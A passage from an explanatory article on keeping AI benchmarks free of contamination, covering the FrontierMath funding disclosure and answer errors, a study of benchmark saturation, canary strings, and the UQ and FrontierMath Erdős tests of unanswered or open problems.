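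Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement in FrontierMath, and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's involvement. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that most had expected only Epoch AI to use their work. In a reply to the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on the material.

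None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems. But even without training on them, a developer with the answers can measure its progress on the test and choose between versions of a model, which a private test is supposed to prevent. The holdout set provides a check, because a model tuned to the other problems should do worse on it. With only 50 problems in the holdout set and 250 outside it, though, the difference in scores would have to be about 15 percentage points to stand out clearly from chance.

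Epoch AI has since set different terms for a collection of unsolved problems. Developers can pay to use the programs that check solutions, and Epoch AI promises in *FrontierMath: Open Problems* to offer them all the same terms and give none exclusive access.

### Mistakes that outsiders can't find

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the reference answers. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that a correction a month later addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12.

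That was about 19 months after the announcement. Only 12 of the remaining 338 problems are public, so other mathematicians had little chance to find the mistakes. Publishing a test doesn't guarantee a quick correction either. SWE-bench Verified was public for a year and a half before OpenAI abandoned it. But outsiders were able to audit its successor, SWE-bench Pro, because they could read the tasks.

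When a benchmark uses crowd verdicts, keeping the test set private prevents outsiders from checking how divided the crowd was and whether rewriting a post changed the story.

### Do private tests last longer?

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML, examined whether private tests are slower to saturate. By their definition, a benchmark is saturated when the best models score close to its apparent ceiling and too close together to tell apart. They measured this with

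saturation = exp(−R²),

where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, divided by the standard error of that gap. Equal scores give 1, and widely spread scores give a value near 0. Of 60 benchmarks, 29 scored at least 0.7, which the researchers count as high.

In a study of 60 benchmarks, researchers found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private ones, and concluded that hiding the test data doesn't seem to prevent saturation. But only four of the benchmarks were private. Even if none of those four had been among the 29 saturated benchmarks, a one-sided comparison of the counts would give p = 0.06, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The sample was therefore too small for this comparison to show a statistically significant advantage for private tests, however large the advantage was.

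The number of benchmarks counted as saturated also depends on how the method adjusts for test size. Akhtar and colleagues treat a test of n questions as though it had only √n, to keep very large tests from dominating. Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 86% on a test of 400 questions. The saturation index is 0.86, which counts as high, if the test is treated as having 20 questions, but 0.05 if all 400 are used. Changing this setting hardly affected the order of the benchmarks, but fewer than one in five stayed in the same category.

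A larger study of saturation still wouldn't show whether private tests prevent recall, because a test can be saturated without being contaminated. Five models could all score 97% on questions written yesterday, which none of them could have memorised. Contamination can also make a test look less saturated. If five models are equally able but only one has memorised some of the answers, that model scores higher and the scores spread out.

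### Canary strings

Benchmark makers who do publish their questions can mark the files with a canary string, a unique, long random code. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks from 2022, helped make this common. Developers can search their training data for the code and delete every document that contains it. Testers can also give a model the beginning of the code and see whether it produces the rest. The rest is practically impossible to guess, so a model that produces it has almost certainly trained on a page that contained the code. That page may only have discussed the benchmark, however.

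The method relies on developers to run the search and on people who copy the file to keep the code in it. OpenAI reported in 2023 that parts of BIG-bench had got into GPT-4's training data by mistake.

In a forum benchmark, the canary string marks the benchmark file but not the original threads. A researcher can add the string to a table of posts in 2026, but not to a story somebody posted in 2019 or to its reposts. A developer who filters out files containing the string will remove the table and keep the threads. If the model then can't complete the string, that is some evidence that it didn't train on the file, but no evidence about whether it trained on the threads.

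### Questions that nobody had answered

A benchmark maker can also use public questions that have no public answers. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) built *UQ*, a test of 500 unanswered questions from Stack Exchange. A model may have read these questions in training, but the threads had no accepted answer for it to memorise.

They started with about three million unanswered questions from 80 Stack Exchange sites and filtered them in three stages:

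| Stage | What a question needed | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | At least two years old, no replies posted as answers, and enough views and votes for its site | 33,916 |
| Language models | Clear, difficult, solvable in principle, and with an objective answer | 7,685 |
| People | Approval by reviewers or, on some busy sites, a place among the top-voted questions | 500 |

In the second stage, GPT-4o tried to answer each question and o4-mini judged the attempt. UQ kept a question only if o4-mini rated the chance that GPT-4o was right at 40% or less on average. This removes easy questions, but it also selects questions that GPT-4o seems to get wrong, so GPT-4o's score on UQ isn't a fair measure of its ability.

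An unanswered question may still have an answer somewhere. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that some questions may have gone unanswered because they got little attention, not because they were hard, and that a model with web search might quickly resolve them. In some of the science fiction questions, for example, someone is trying to find the title of a half-remembered book. Commenters may also have left hints under a question without posting an answer. UQ therefore greatly reduces the risk of recall but doesn't remove it.

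Of the test's 500 questions, 308 come from two mathematics sites. Using unanswered questions wouldn't work for crowd verdicts. If nobody has judged a post on r/AmItheAsshole, a model can't have memorised the verdict, but there is also no verdict to compare its answer with.

### Checking answers without a key

UQ has no reference answers, so Nie and colleagues use language models to reject bad answers and then ask people to check the rest. Their main validator runs three checks on each answer using OpenAI's o3:

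1. It infers what question the answer seems to address and compares that with the real one.
2. It looks for factual and logical errors.
3. It judges whether the answer is correct and complete.

It runs each check three times, and a single failure is enough to reject the answer.

The researchers tested validators on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which does have reference answers. The main validator made the right decision about 82% of the time, but rejecting every answer would have been right 87% of the time, because only about 13% of the answers were correct. A more informative measure is the share of passed answers that were correct, which was 31%. The validator also rejected about two thirds of the correct answers.

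The ranking of models also changed unpredictably from one validator to another, and simple validators tended to overrate answers from their own developer's models. Nie and colleagues therefore rank models only by answers that people have confirmed. These are the counts from September 2025, with GPT-5 added from the project's website:

| Model | Answers that passed the validator | Answers people checked | Confirmed correct |
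|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 75 | 46 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 | 10 | 3 |
| o4-mini | 25 | 14 | 2 |
| o3 | 44 | 25 | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 11 | 5 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 88 | not given | 0 |

At least one answer passed the validator for 144 of the 500 questions. Before GPT-5 was added, experts and the people who asked the questions checked 91 of these and confirmed a correct answer for ten. Many wrong answers cited sources that don't exist. A larger share of the unchecked answers may be correct, because it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right.

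In June 2026, UQ's *About Unsolved Questions* still listed only ten solved questions and nine models, all from 2025. The zero for GPT-5 means nobody had confirmed any of its 88 answers, so some may be correct. These results therefore don't show how well the models of late 2026 would do.

A newer test, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), avoids the wait for human experts. It uses 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026, selected from Bloom's website about the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The check needs no reference answer, but the method works only for questions that people can state formally, which excludes much of what people ask on Stack Exchange.

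In the first results, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems and four other models solved none. By October 29, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, including solutions from outside the official test. OpenAI had settled many of them that month by releasing more than 700 proofs.

Once someone publishes a proof, later models can train on it. Epoch AI deals with this by leaving out problems solved before a model's training cutoff and comparing all the models on the rest. UQ could do the same, but either test shrinks with every solution unless its makers keep adding unanswered questions.
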